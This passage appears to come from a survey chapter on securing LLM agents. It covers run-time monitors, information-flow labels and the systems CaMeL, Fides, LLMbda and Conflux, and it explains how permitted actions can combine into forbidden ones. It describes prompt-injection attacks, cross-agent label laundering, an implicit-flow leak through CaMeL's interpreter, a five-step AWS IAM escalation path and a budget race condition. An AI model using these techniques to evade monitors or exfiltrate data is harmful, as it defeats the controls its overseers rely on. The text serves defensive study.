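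The rule also blocks harmless emails, because the automaton registers that the assistant read a file but not where the text went. An assistant that opens record 40 by mistake cannot send the report, even if it uses nothing from that record. If the approved records are themselves confidential, the assistant can never finish the task.

Monitors of this type are easy to combine. When several run together, they enforce all of their rules, so Dana could add a second automaton that allows only one email, and only to the partner firm.

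### Monitors that edit actions

A monitor can do more than stop a run. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four types. A truncation automaton can only stop the program, a suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions. An *edit automaton* can do all of these. The paper judges monitors by whether they are sound, meaning that everything they output obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that they preserve the meaning of runs that already obey it.

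Suppose Dana's company requires that any report sent outside must also go into an archive, in either order. The assistant sends the report, then archives it. The trace breaks the rule after the first step and obeys it after the second, so the rule is not a trace-safety property. A monitor that can only stop the run would have to refuse the email, although the assistant was about to comply. An edit automaton can hold the email until the assistant archives the report, then let both actions through. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of a market, where the monitor holds back a customer's apples until the customer has paid.

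The benefit depends on whether the monitor may delay actions. If it must pass on each valid action before the program takes its next step, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, then all four types enforce exactly the trace-safety properties. If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any computable rule on single finite traces by holding back every action until the trace so far obeys the rule, then releasing what it has held.

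*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the analysis to programs that may never end, such as an agent that watches an inbox. Edit automata can still enforce more than trace-safety properties on these programs, but the proof no longer covers every rule.

A monitor has fewer chances to delay an agent's actions than these theorems suggest. It can't hold back reads, because the assistant must see the record it asked for before choosing its next step. It can hold back an email, which returns only a confirmation, but it should then tell the assistant that the email is waiting, because a false confirmation would mislead the assistant about what it has done. Ligatti and colleagues add that a monitor cannot insert an action that needs a password it does not have, and may fail to enforce a rule if it cannot see the relevant actions.

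Editing what a program receives can also help. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this rule exactly, because checking it means comparing what the program does with what it would have done without the file. But somebody can rewrite the program so that its directory listings leave the file out. The rewritten program obeys the rule, and nobody has to decide whether the original would have broken it.

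Nobody can rewrite a language model in this way, but a platform can wrap the records tool so that it lists and returns only the approved records. Record 40 then never reaches the assistant, so the monitor doesn't need to block the report. This works better than the automaton for Dana's task, as long as somebody can specify the approved records beforehand.

### What the user wanted

Bhatia and Neuman distinguish between whether an action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. A system can check before a payment whether it is within budget and confirm afterwards that it was, but it can't confirm in the same way that an action matched the user's intent. User feedback is a poor substitute because it shows what users tolerated, not what they originally meant. Bhatia and Neuman argue that intent has no formal definition, so they don't rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns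 well-defined properties. They report that SentinelAgent, a system for controlling chains of agents, also treats intent as checkable only probabilistically.

They recommend that systems give a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, openly uncertain estimate for intent, with more caution for actions that are hard to reverse. This is sensible, but some parts of intent can be made into rules. Dana wanted the report to go only to one person at the partner firm. Once the task grant names that person, a monitor can enforce this part of Dana's intent. It still takes judgement to decide whether the report emphasises the right findings.

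A formal model called AIOracle takes a similar view of usefulness. It borrows from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game between a system and an attacker. An AIOracle learns a model from data, then produces a result from a prompt and a context. A predicate φ is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. The definitions use φ but assume that no algorithm can compute it. For example, if a user asks when the next meeting is, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless, and only a person can judge that reliably.

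The system is *p-complete* if, with no attacker present, its results satisfy φ with probability at least *p*. In the security game, an attacker chooses the prompt and may have further powers, such as adding text to the context, inspecting the model or altering its training data. The attacker wins if φ is false for the result, apart from trivial wins, such as training the model to state a falsehood and then asking for it. Since the system fails with probability up to 1 − *p* anyway, the attacker's advantage is

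Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − *p*).

The system is secure up to a bound ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage greater than ε. This defines "secure" precisely but does not provide an automatic test, because somebody still has to judge the results.

The model also includes a design with two components. A "creative" component writes code for the agent to run, and a "boring" one checks that code against written requirements before it runs. If the boring component rejects the code, the system returns nothing. A theorem states that if each component is complete and secure for its own part of φ, the combination is complete and secure for all of φ. Dana would most like to know whether each component has these properties, but the proof assumes that it does. The proof shows how guarantees combine, but it doesn't establish that any existing model has one.

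The design works only if the creative component writes code with enough structure and documentation for the checker to verify. The checker can reject any program it cannot prove safe, so it does not have to decide every program correctly, and Rice's theorem does not rule it out. A model whose code is rejected fails at its task but does no damage. Schneider describes an earlier form of this idea, *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that a machine can check before running the program.

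That is true only if the checker never accepts a faulty proof. In the AIOracle model, the boring component is a trained system, so an attacker can search for harmful code that it wrongly accepts. Dana would still need the operating system to limit any script that passes the check.

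## Tracking where data goes and who influenced an action

A right to read a record doesn't limit where its text may go next. Even if the operating system confines a script to the approved records, the script can return text from them to the assistant, which can mail it anywhere its *send* right allows. Zhou and Zhang note that a task like Dana's needs a separate permission at each step: reading a record, passing it to an outside service, showing the draft to the helper and mailing the report.

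The easiest way to close this gap is to write the rule into the prompt. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well that works on five models from DeepSeek and Anthropic. Each model had to draft a product offer. Its prompt contained an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which the model was authorised to pass on. In five out of six sessions, the prompt also contained a memo claiming that a review required these details. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied at least one of the details into its tool call in 20.8 percent of sessions, the lowest rate of the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 75.0 percent, the highest.

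That range includes sessions where the prompt stated no privacy rule. Models leaked in 40 of the 90 sessions with a stated rule. The strictest wording banned all four details for this purpose and destination and took precedence over any memo. With that wording, the two DeepSeek models leaked in none of their 12 sessions, while the three Claude models leaked in 8 of 18. Haiku's low overall rate may be misleading, because the researchers could recover tool arguments from only 14 of its 24 responses.

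The study was small, with 24 sessions per model, and the researchers captured the calls without sending them. Newer models may do better. But the same sentence had such different effects across models that Dana could not treat it as a boundary. A boundary requires a component outside the model that tracks where each piece of text came from.

### Confinement and labels

Lampson described the underlying difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to use somebody else's program without letting it pass the customer's data to its owner. The program could write the data to a file or encode them in the bill it sends. It could also signal through a *covert channel*, one that nobody intended for communication, for example by varying how heavily it uses the processor. Lampson also observed that confinement has to extend to any program that a confined program calls, unless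 that program is trusted:

confined(*p*) and calls(*p*, *q*) ⇒ trusted(*q*) or confined(*q*).

If the assistant is confined but the helper is neither confined nor trusted, the assistant can leak a record by asking the helper about it.

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gave a general way to track data through such calls. Every piece of data *x* has a label ℓ(*x*), the labels are ordered by a relation ⊑, and data may move from *x* to *y* only if ℓ(*x*) ⊑ ℓ(*y*). Anything computed from both *x* and *y* gets the label ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*), called the *join*, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

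A label can simply be a set of permitted readers, as in one version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use for agents. The join is then the intersection of the sets. Suppose that Dana and the recipient at the partner firm may both read record 12, but only Dana may read record 40. A draft based on both gets the label

{Dana, recipient} ∩ {Dana} = {Dana},

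so a monitor refuses to mail it to the partner firm. A draft based only on record 12 may go out, even if another part of the system has opened record 40. The security automaton for Dana's task could not make this distinction.

The distinction disappears once a language model reads both records, since nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced a given sentence. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's output the join of the labels on everything in its context. If the assistant has read record 40, everything it writes afterwards is for Dana only. A useful system has to keep data with restrictive labels out of the context until the model needs it.

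### Integrity and noninterference

Labels can also protect an action from bad data. Biba's report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives every subject *s* and object *o* an integrity level *i*, with higher levels for more trustworthy sources. Under the strict rule, a subject may read an object only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*) and write to it only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*). An assistant that has to read outside email could hardly work under this rule.

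Biba's *low-water-mark* version lets a subject read anything but lowers its level to match:

*i*(*s*) ← min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)).

After reading a web page, the assistant has the page's level and can no longer change anything that requires a higher one. This restriction applies whether or not anyone detects an injected instruction in the page.

Goguen and Meseguer, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), defined the goal that such mechanisms serve. Let *w* be a sequence of commands, and let purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) be the same sequence without the commands issued by a group *G*. The group does not interfere with an observer *v* if, for every *w*,

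out<sub>*v*</sub>(*w*) = out<sub>*v*</sub>(purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*)).

*Noninterference* means that *v* sees exactly what *v* would have seen if *G* had done nothing. The same idea applies to data. For confidentiality, changing record 40 must not change what the partner firm receives. For integrity, changing a web page must not change which tools the assistant calls. Checking either condition requires comparing runs.

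Noninterference rules out two kinds of flow. In an *explicit flow*, the assistant copies a passage from record 40 into the report. In an *implicit flow*, the assistant lets the record determine what it does, without copying any of it. For example, if it emails the partner firm only when record 40 mentions a dismissal, even an empty email reveals that the record mentions one.

Full noninterference would forbid some things Dana wants, so practical systems allow exceptions. *Declassification* relaxes a confidentiality label, as when Dana approves sending the partner firm a summary of a confidential record. *Endorsement* relaxes an integrity label. If the recipient's new address arrives in an outside email, Dana can check it and tell the system to treat it as trusted. Each exception should come from someone with the authority to make it.

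### CaMeL and the boundary between agents

CaMeL, the defence that ran in the door-access test, keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program. For Dana's task, the program might be:

```
records = read_records("approved")
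draft = quarantined_model("Write the report", records)
send_mail("partner", draft)
```

An interpreter runs the program and stores tool results in variables that the planner never sees. A second, *quarantined* model with no tools reads the records and writes the draft. An instruction hidden in record 12 can distort the draft but cannot add a second email. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before every tool call. Without such a policy, an attacker can still change the arguments of a planned call, as in the door-access test.

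In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attacks against each of five models. An average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 percent when each agent ran under it. Most of the improvement came from older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 1.5 percent to zero for Claude Fable 5. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

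All the remaining attacks crossed a boundary between agents. In a demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent pasted a summary of them into a request asking a third agent to send it to a colleague. The summary included a line from the database with an instruction to email the details to an outside address. The third agent's planner treated the whole request, including that line, as its user's instruction. Each agent had followed a plan based only on input it treated as trusted, but the untrusted data had lost its label as it passed between agents.

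Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this with a protocol called multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keep their labels when they move to another agent. No attack succeeded against this version. It reduced completion of the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Untrusted data can still influence which planned branch the agents follow.

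### Fides: labels in the agent loop

A CaMeL planner must write its program before it sees any results. Fides, built by Costa and colleagues, instead lets the model choose one call at a time and attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to every message, argument and result. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the current context, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, ask an isolated model about it, or read its contents, which gives the model's own context the more restrictive label.

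Before each tool call, Fides checks one or both of two policies. One allows a consequential action only if it comes from a trusted context, and the other allows data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. These results are from 2025, and later models resist injection far better on their own.

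Fides's confidentiality guarantee, called *explicit secrecy*, is deliberately weaker than full noninterference. It covers copied data but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of calls, so the partner firm could still learn something about record 40 from whether an email arrived. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would essentially ban any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

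### LLMbda: a proof that covers implicit flows

A run-time tracker can also miss implicit flows that it is supposed to catch. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an example in CaMeL's interpreter. Adapted to Dana's records, it looks like this:

```
leak = True
skip = True
if "dismissed" in record_40:
    skip = False
if skip:
    leak = False
if leak:
    send_mail("stranger", "yes")
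```

If record 40 contains the word, *skip* becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the line that changes *leak*, so *leak* stays true and keeps its public label. Because the condition is labeled public, the interpreter allows the email. If the word is absent, no email goes out, so the stranger learns the answer either way.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries failed programs in an outer loop that doesn't track labels. A program can leak one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocks it, and repeated attempts can leak the rest. A planner that has seen only Dana's request is unlikely to write programs that exploit this, so the flaws matter mainly if the planning model is compromised or pursues a goal of its own.

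LLMbda is a small programming language designed to exclude them. Its programs can prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value and every conversation has a label. If a secret has influenced which branch a program is in, any attempt to change a public conversation there stops the run.

The central theorem has to allow for models that answer at random and programs that may never finish. Take two starting points that look the same to an observer, and let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the observer sees result *q* from each. The theorem guarantees a third function ω, with a total of at most 1, such that

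μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν are equal, so the observer learns nothing. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them is at most the average of the programs' probabilities of not finishing. For example, if those probabilities are 2 and 4 percent, the distance is at most 3 percent. To construct ω, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips any computation as soon as its label goes above what the observer may see. This gives the same ω for both starting points, and ω assigns every result at least as much probability as the real run does.

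The proof assistant Lean checked the theorem, which covers every program in the language, including those that run generated code. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot leak secrets. Both theorems depend on correct labels and on checks at every sensitive tool. The current model treats all tools and data sources as part of the program.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent in LLMbda, called Randori, and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They ran each task three times:

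| | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, no policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 64.6% | 2 of 864 |

The completion rates have margins of error of about 20 percentage points or more, so Randori and CaMeL without policy checks are about equally useful. About two-thirds of the attacks required a tool call that would not normally appear in the plan, so separating planning from data would usually stop those attacks without any labels. A third model, Qwen3.7-plus, also completed 75 percent of the tasks in Randori, and no attack on it succeeded.

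### Conflux: everyone who influenced an action must be authorised

A label such as "untrusted" treats all outside sources alike, but a colleague may be a good source for one action and a bad one for another. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) replaces the label with the names of the people and agents behind the data. In the paper's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with a status from Ben's report. Both have influenced the update, so the system allows it only if both have permission to update customer records.

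For a run *e* and a proposed action *a*, the *decision context* DC(*e*, *a*) contains the authors of everything the agent has read and of the arguments that matter for authorisation. Let *P*(*u*, *a*) mean that the organisation's existing access control system allows principal *u* to perform *a*. The system permits the action only if DC(*e*, *a*) is known and not empty, and

*P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in DC(*e*, *a*).

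The system needs no special rule for injected instructions. If a stranger's web page leads the agent to try to create a calendar event, the system refuses because the stranger is in the decision context and has no right to create one. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accordingly define privilege escalation as an action influenced by anyone who lacks permission for it. A system can record permissions and authors, unlike the set of actions a task needs, on which Ji and colleagues based their definition.

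The rule resembles Biba's low-water mark in that reading more can only reduce what the agent may do. Unlike Biba's, it records every author's identity, so a source can block one action without affecting another.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that some information from outside the model is necessary. Suppose a file asks the assistant to delete an old record. In one run, Dana wrote the file, and she has the right to delete the record. In another, an outsider without that right wrote exactly the same text. The user's request and everything the model sees are the same in both runs. A deterministic rule that uses only this information must give the same answer both times, so it either wrongly allows the outsider's deletion or wrongly refuses Dana's. Adding the author's name to the text would not help, because the outsider could type Dana's name.

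Their proof shows that no such rule can stop every unauthorised action and still allow every authorised one. They state the conclusion a little too strongly when they claim that no such rule can guarantee that an unauthorised action never gets through. A rule that refuses everything guarantees this, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

Their main theorem is that no action covered by the rule escalates privileges, given five assumptions:

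1. *Mediation.* Every such action goes through the check. It runs only if the authorisation rule and the separate rules on reading, visibility, consent and arguments all allow it.
2. *Accurate provenance.* The system records everyone whose input influenced the action, including the choice of tool or recipient, and anyone who controlled which messages reached the model. A document derived from others keeps all their authors.
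3. *Conformance.* The software applies the rule as stated.
4. *Binding and rechecking.* The action that runs is the one that the system checked. The system checks it again against current permissions at the moment it runs.
5. *Known context.* The decision context includes at least one principal and no unknown ones.

The proof follows the run event by event. By the second assumption, the decision context includes everyone who influenced an action. The first, third and fifth ensure that the action takes place only if all of them are permitted to perform it, and the fourth ensures that neither the action nor the permissions have changed since the check.

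Accurate provenance is the hardest of these to achieve. If Ava copies an attacker's text into a new document and the system lists only Ava as the author, the attacker is missing from the decision context. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also describe a gateway, controlled by an attacker, that forwards a harmless message from a trusted person and suppresses another that contradicts it. The attacker has influenced the agent without writing anything, and ordinary authorship records would not show it.

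Even with perfect records, the rule does not stop an attacker from using rights they already have. If everyone in the company may make payments, a colleague's hidden instruction can trigger one. The permissions also apply to kinds of action, so they don't ensure that a payment's amount or destination is safe. The theorem doesn't cover messages, so Dana's email to the partner firm would depend on the separate rules about visibility and consent.

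There is little evidence yet about how Conflux works in practice. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt searched small finite models exhaustively, up to set limits, and found no violation of the rule in the main runs. Another check used a model with one principal, one action and one permission. Their AgentDojo runs only read data, so they did not test whether Conflux would stop a harmful action or how many useful actions it would block.

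### When labels block useful work

The main objection to all these systems is that restrictions accumulate. A join is never less restrictive than its parts, and in Conflux every new author can only remove permissions. An assistant that reads enough sources may end up unable to do anything. Policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completed. In Costa and colleagues' tests, they reduced the share of Slack tasks that a simple GPT-4o agent completed from 93.3 percent to 20.0 percent.

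Inaccurate records make this worse. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared ways of recording authorship in simulated cases that included 208 safe tasks. The system refused 35 of the safe tasks when it counted everyone who *might* have written a document, and none when it counted only authenticated contributors. The cases involved no language model, but they suggest that poor information about authors is part of the problem.

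Selective inspection keeps data hidden until the model needs them. Suppose a user asks an agent to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. In Fides, the isolated model can read the emails and answer only yes or no, so the planner learns one bit and never sees the text. A policy can permit actions based on such an answer because an attacker can do little with one bit. With policy checks on, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the simple agent when both used GPT-4o, and its lead was twice as large with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

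Even a one-bit answer can be unsafe to trust. Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release. A "yes" could lead to the whole draft being released, so it should count only if the source has the authority to approve the release.

Endorsement lets an agent complete more tasks but increases the risk of attack. Without it, Randori's completion rate fell from 75.0 to 62.5 percent with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6 to 54.2 percent with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks on Randori depended on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file in its plan, before reading it. Blocking endorsement stops this attack but also stops the legitimate payment, because both have the same labels. Dana would do better to endorse specific contents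 after seeing them than to let the model endorse a source in advance.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent built on Fides that uses endorsement this way. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia doesn't offer this shortcut for declassification, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

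Prudentia also tells the model which policies apply and makes it give a justification before looking inside a variable. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9 percent more tasks without human help than Fides and reduced requests for approval by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues add that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based systems because researchers counted a task as failed if it needed human approval, while unprotected agents could act as if a person had approved everything.

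The order in which an agent reads and acts also affects which actions it may perform. Suppose Ava may perform one action and Ben another, and each action needs only the document written by the person who may perform it. Under Conflux, an agent that reads both documents first can perform neither action. If it reads Ava's document and performs her action before reading Ben's, her action is allowed. Ben's action then needs a separate branch that has not read Ava's document, because Ava otherwise stays in the context as an author. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt allow such branches in their planning model, but they haven't shown that a language model can find these plans reliably.

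Changing the order doesn't help if a single action needs both documents and one of their authors isn't authorised to perform it. The agent then has to leave the action undone unless someone with authority over the permissions changes them.

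## How permitted operations combine into forbidden effects

Labels and records of authorship help a monitor judge one action at a time. A series of actions can pass every such check and still have an effect that Dana ruled out. Suppose she lets the assistant buy one licence for a charting program. An order for one licence passes the check, but two such orders together exceed what she approved.

Let auth(*s*, *a*) mean that the monitor allows action *a* when the system is in state *s*, and let Φ be the policy that the whole task must satisfy. A trace is *locally authorised* if auth(*s*, *a*) holds for every action *a* in it, where *s* is the state in which the agent attempts *a*. *Escalation by composition* is a violation of Φ by locally authorised traces. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) calls this a compositional authorisation failure and includes both a single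 trace that violates Φ and a set of traces that violate it only jointly.

The problem takes four forms, and a monitor needs different information to detect each:

| Form | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining rights | An agent may start jobs and attach roles to them, so it starts one with an administrator's role | The rules by which rights change |
| Joining effects | An agent reads a confidential record, then mails a stranger | The history of the run |
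| Exceeding a total | Two agents, each with a limit of one item, buy two | A count that all the agents share |
| Differing between runs | The meeting time an agent offers depends on a secret | Other runs of the same agent |

### Gaining rights through a cloud role

Companies that rent computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) control access through its identity system, IAM. An IAM *role* has its own set of rights, which a person or program can take on temporarily. A job running on AWS acts with the rights of the role attached to it.

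Suppose the assistant may start jobs and choose their roles, but has no right to read the payroll. It can still write a job that copies the payroll, attach the payroll administrator's role and start the job. The assistant's authority therefore includes the rights of every role it can attach, even though its own row in the access matrix lists none of them.

An analyst can draw each role as a point, with an arrow from one role to another if a holder of the first can gain use of the second. The assistant could then do anything allowed to the roles it can reach by following arrows from its starting point, much as in a take-grant graph. But an attacker in IAM can also rewrite policies, which changes the arrows. To account for this, the analyst needs a larger graph in which each point is a configuration, consisting of the policies in force and the credentials the attacker holds, and each arrow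 is an action that IAM allows in that configuration. An attack is a path to a configuration that allows the forbidden action.

Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, built a tool that searches for such paths. In their example, a department's administrator role can create and change any role whose name starts with "dept2/", except itself. A storage area called "classified" is readable only by roles whose names start with "dept1/", and its policy explicitly denies everyone else. An attacker who has the administrator's credentials can still read it in five steps:

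1. Create a new role with a name that starts with "dept2/".
2. Give that role full rights over storage.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the storage area's policy, including its denial.
5. Read the classified files.

This path depends on a deletion. AWS policies, unlike the commands of Harrison and colleagues, can contain explicit denials, so deleting a denial can allow access that it had blocked.

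To keep the model finite, Shevrin and Margalit treated each policy as unchanged, updated or deleted, and limited the number of resources the attacker could create. They assumed that an attacker who updates a policy makes it as permissive as possible. A solver then looked for an attack of one step, then two, and so on.

In accounts with 200 to 700 resources, the tool found planted attacks of up to five steps in under 40 seconds. It took about six and a half minutes to find a two-step attack in a group of 80 accounts. A security team at a large financial institution used it on about 100 accounts that were not yet in production. The team asked 141 questions of the form "who can reach this target?" and got results for 99. About 60 percent of the results needed only one step, and some of those involved people who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the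 findings needed fixing. In one case, somebody had copied a policy from another account and left the old account number in it, so a denial had no effect.

The searches stopped at ten steps, so, like the Alloy search, they could miss a longer attack. The model also covers only the IAM techniques that someone has added to it. Still, before giving an agent a cloud credential, an operator could run this search from that credential. It can reveal paths, like the five-step one, that a list of the agent's direct rights would miss.

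### Separation of duty and the Brewer–Nash rule

Accountants guarded against harmful combinations of permitted steps long before computers. Under *separation of duty*, one person may not carry out two steps that together make fraud easy, such as entering a payment and approving it. The static version never lets one person hold both rights, while the dynamic version lets a person hold both but not use both in the same session.

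David Brewer and Michael Nash published a related rule in 1989 for consultants who advise competing firms. Let *c*(*o*) be the company that a file *o* is about, and *k*(*o*) the group of competitors to which that company belongs. A consultant may read *o* only if, for every file *o*′ that the consultant has already read,

*c*(*o*′) = *c*(*o*) or *k*(*o*′) ≠ *k*(*o*).

A new consultant may open a file on either of two rival banks. After opening a file on Bank A, the consultant can no longer open files on Bank B but can still open files on an oil company. The consultant's rights depend on which files the consultant has already opened.

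Restricting what consultants can read does not stop them from passing information on. If one consultant advises Bank A and an oil company, and another advises Bank B and the same oil company, the first could copy a note about Bank A into the oil company's file, where the second could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore let consultants write to a company's files only if they have read no other company's confidential files. This prevents the leak, but a consultant who has read the confidential files of two clients can no longer write to either client's files. An agent that prepares reports for several clients would have the same problem unless a separate instance handled each client.

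### Forbidden pairs of actions

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies a similar rule to types of action. An agent's scope (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*) lists the resources, action types and data classes it may use, and *X* is the set of pairs of action types that must not both occur in a session. For example, *X* might pair "read" with "send outside". The monitor keeps one history for the session, so the assistant can't get around the rule by reading a record and having the helper send it.

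Muruaga proves a theorem called *composition soundness*. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires some particular pair of action types, and *X* contains such a pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome. Any sequence that did would include both types from some pair in *X*, and the monitor would have refused the later action because the history already contained the earlier one.

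The theorem assumes that *X* is complete and does not change during the session. The monitor must also admit actions one at a time, since two agents asking at the same moment could otherwise both pass a check against the same old history. Completeness is the hardest condition to meet, because somebody has to think of every forbidden outcome. The work was manageable in Muruaga's tests, where each set of tools needed three to nine pairs, plus up to eight longer sequences for attacks such as reading a file, writing it elsewhere and then sending it internally.

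A ban on combining "read" and "send outside" would block Dana's report, which needs both. Muruaga allows the person who starts the session to lift such a ban by declaring a task that needs both actions. The theorem then no longer covers leaks that use that pair, so the monitor has to rely on its other checks, such as whether record 40 is among the resources Dana named.

Muruaga tested the monitor on the attacks in InjecAgent and AgentDojo. It blocked all 544 of InjecAgent's data-stealing attacks, but 39.9 percent succeeded when one pair was missing from *X*. Of the 510 attacks meant to cause harm directly, 60.4 percent succeeded even when *X* was complete, because they needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

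For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call into the run after the first legitimate one, as if the model had already given in. There were 609 combinations of a task and an attack:

| Attack | Succeeded without the monitor | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

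This is a good test of the monitor because the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists the attacks. However, checks on the declared task and on approvals also contributed, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the forbidden pairs alone. Of the 18 attacks that got through, 14 used the same type of action as the task. The monitor can't distinguish a calendar entry the attacker wants from one the user wants if both count as "write". In the other four attacks, *X* lacked the pair "read" and "delete".

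The monitor also blocked useful work. Across 949 combinations, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower with the monitor than without it. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions.

The history lasts for only one session. In one of Muruaga's own attacks, the agent read the data in one session and sent them in the next, and the monitor allowed it. Keeping the history for longer would stop this, but an agent that had once read something confidential might then never be allowed to send mail again. There is little evidence about how long to keep the history. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions.

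*AgentCap* (2026) describes another monitor with mutually exclusive rights. It also uses prerequisites, budgets and records of where data came from. No attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded against this monitor in AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Its authority is also tied to a session, and the paper leaves tracking across an agent's persistent memory to future work.

### Following the data between steps

A monitor can avoid banning whole pairs of actions if it checks whether the second action uses data from the first. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, part of the internet's public address book. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but the value is the server's secret key, and copying it into the record exposes it to anyone who can read the record.

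Agents often carry out attacks like this. Without a monitor, they completed the harmful step in 23 of 52 runs when the attack was built into ordinary-looking work, and in 12 of 46 runs when the wording made it more obvious. The two sets used different tasks, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

AGATE stores fingerprints of overlapping 12-character windows of the text an agent reads, and compares them with what the agent later sends across a boundary. If they match and the policy forbids that flow, AGATE refuses the call, and it makes this decision without a language model.

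The method can miss text that the agent rewrites and block text that it reuses legitimately. In one test, a file falsely claimed that the user had given standing approval for deleting mail permanently. AGATE blocked a call because its arguments matched the file, but the agent then reworded them and reached the simulated deletion tool. AGATE also refused calls in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. Five of those eight refusals occurred because the agent was reusing text for a legitimate reason, as most file work requires. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of these tasks failed as a result.

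### Two agents and one item

Permitted operations can together exceed a limit even if no agent reads anything secret. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two purchasing agents, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two items.

Giving each agent a narrower permission doesn't solve this. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) observes that two agents can hold the same narrow scope when only one of them may use the last unit. Some credentials carry a budget, but it is usually only a ceiling. *AIP* (2026) proposes a protocol for passing authority between agents in which a token with a budget of 50 cents does not record how much the agent has spent. The protocol leaves tracking the total to the system that runs the agents.

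The obvious remedy is a shared record of how many items remain. This is still not safe if an agent checks the record and updates it in separate steps:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "1 left" | | 1 left |
| 2 | | Reads "1 left" | 1 left |
| 3 | Buys an item, writes "0 left" | | 0 left |
| 4 | | Buys an item, writes "0 left" | 0 left |

The agents have bought two items, and the record looks as if they had kept to the limit. To prevent this, the system has to check and reserve in one indivisible step:

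```
reserve(n):        # no other request may run until this ends
    if remaining >= n:
        remaining = remaining - n
        return yes
    return no
```

The number remaining starts at the limit, goes down by one for every item reserved, and never falls below zero. The agents therefore cannot reserve more than the limit in total, whatever order their requests arrive in. If every purchase needs a reservation, they cannot buy more than the limit either.

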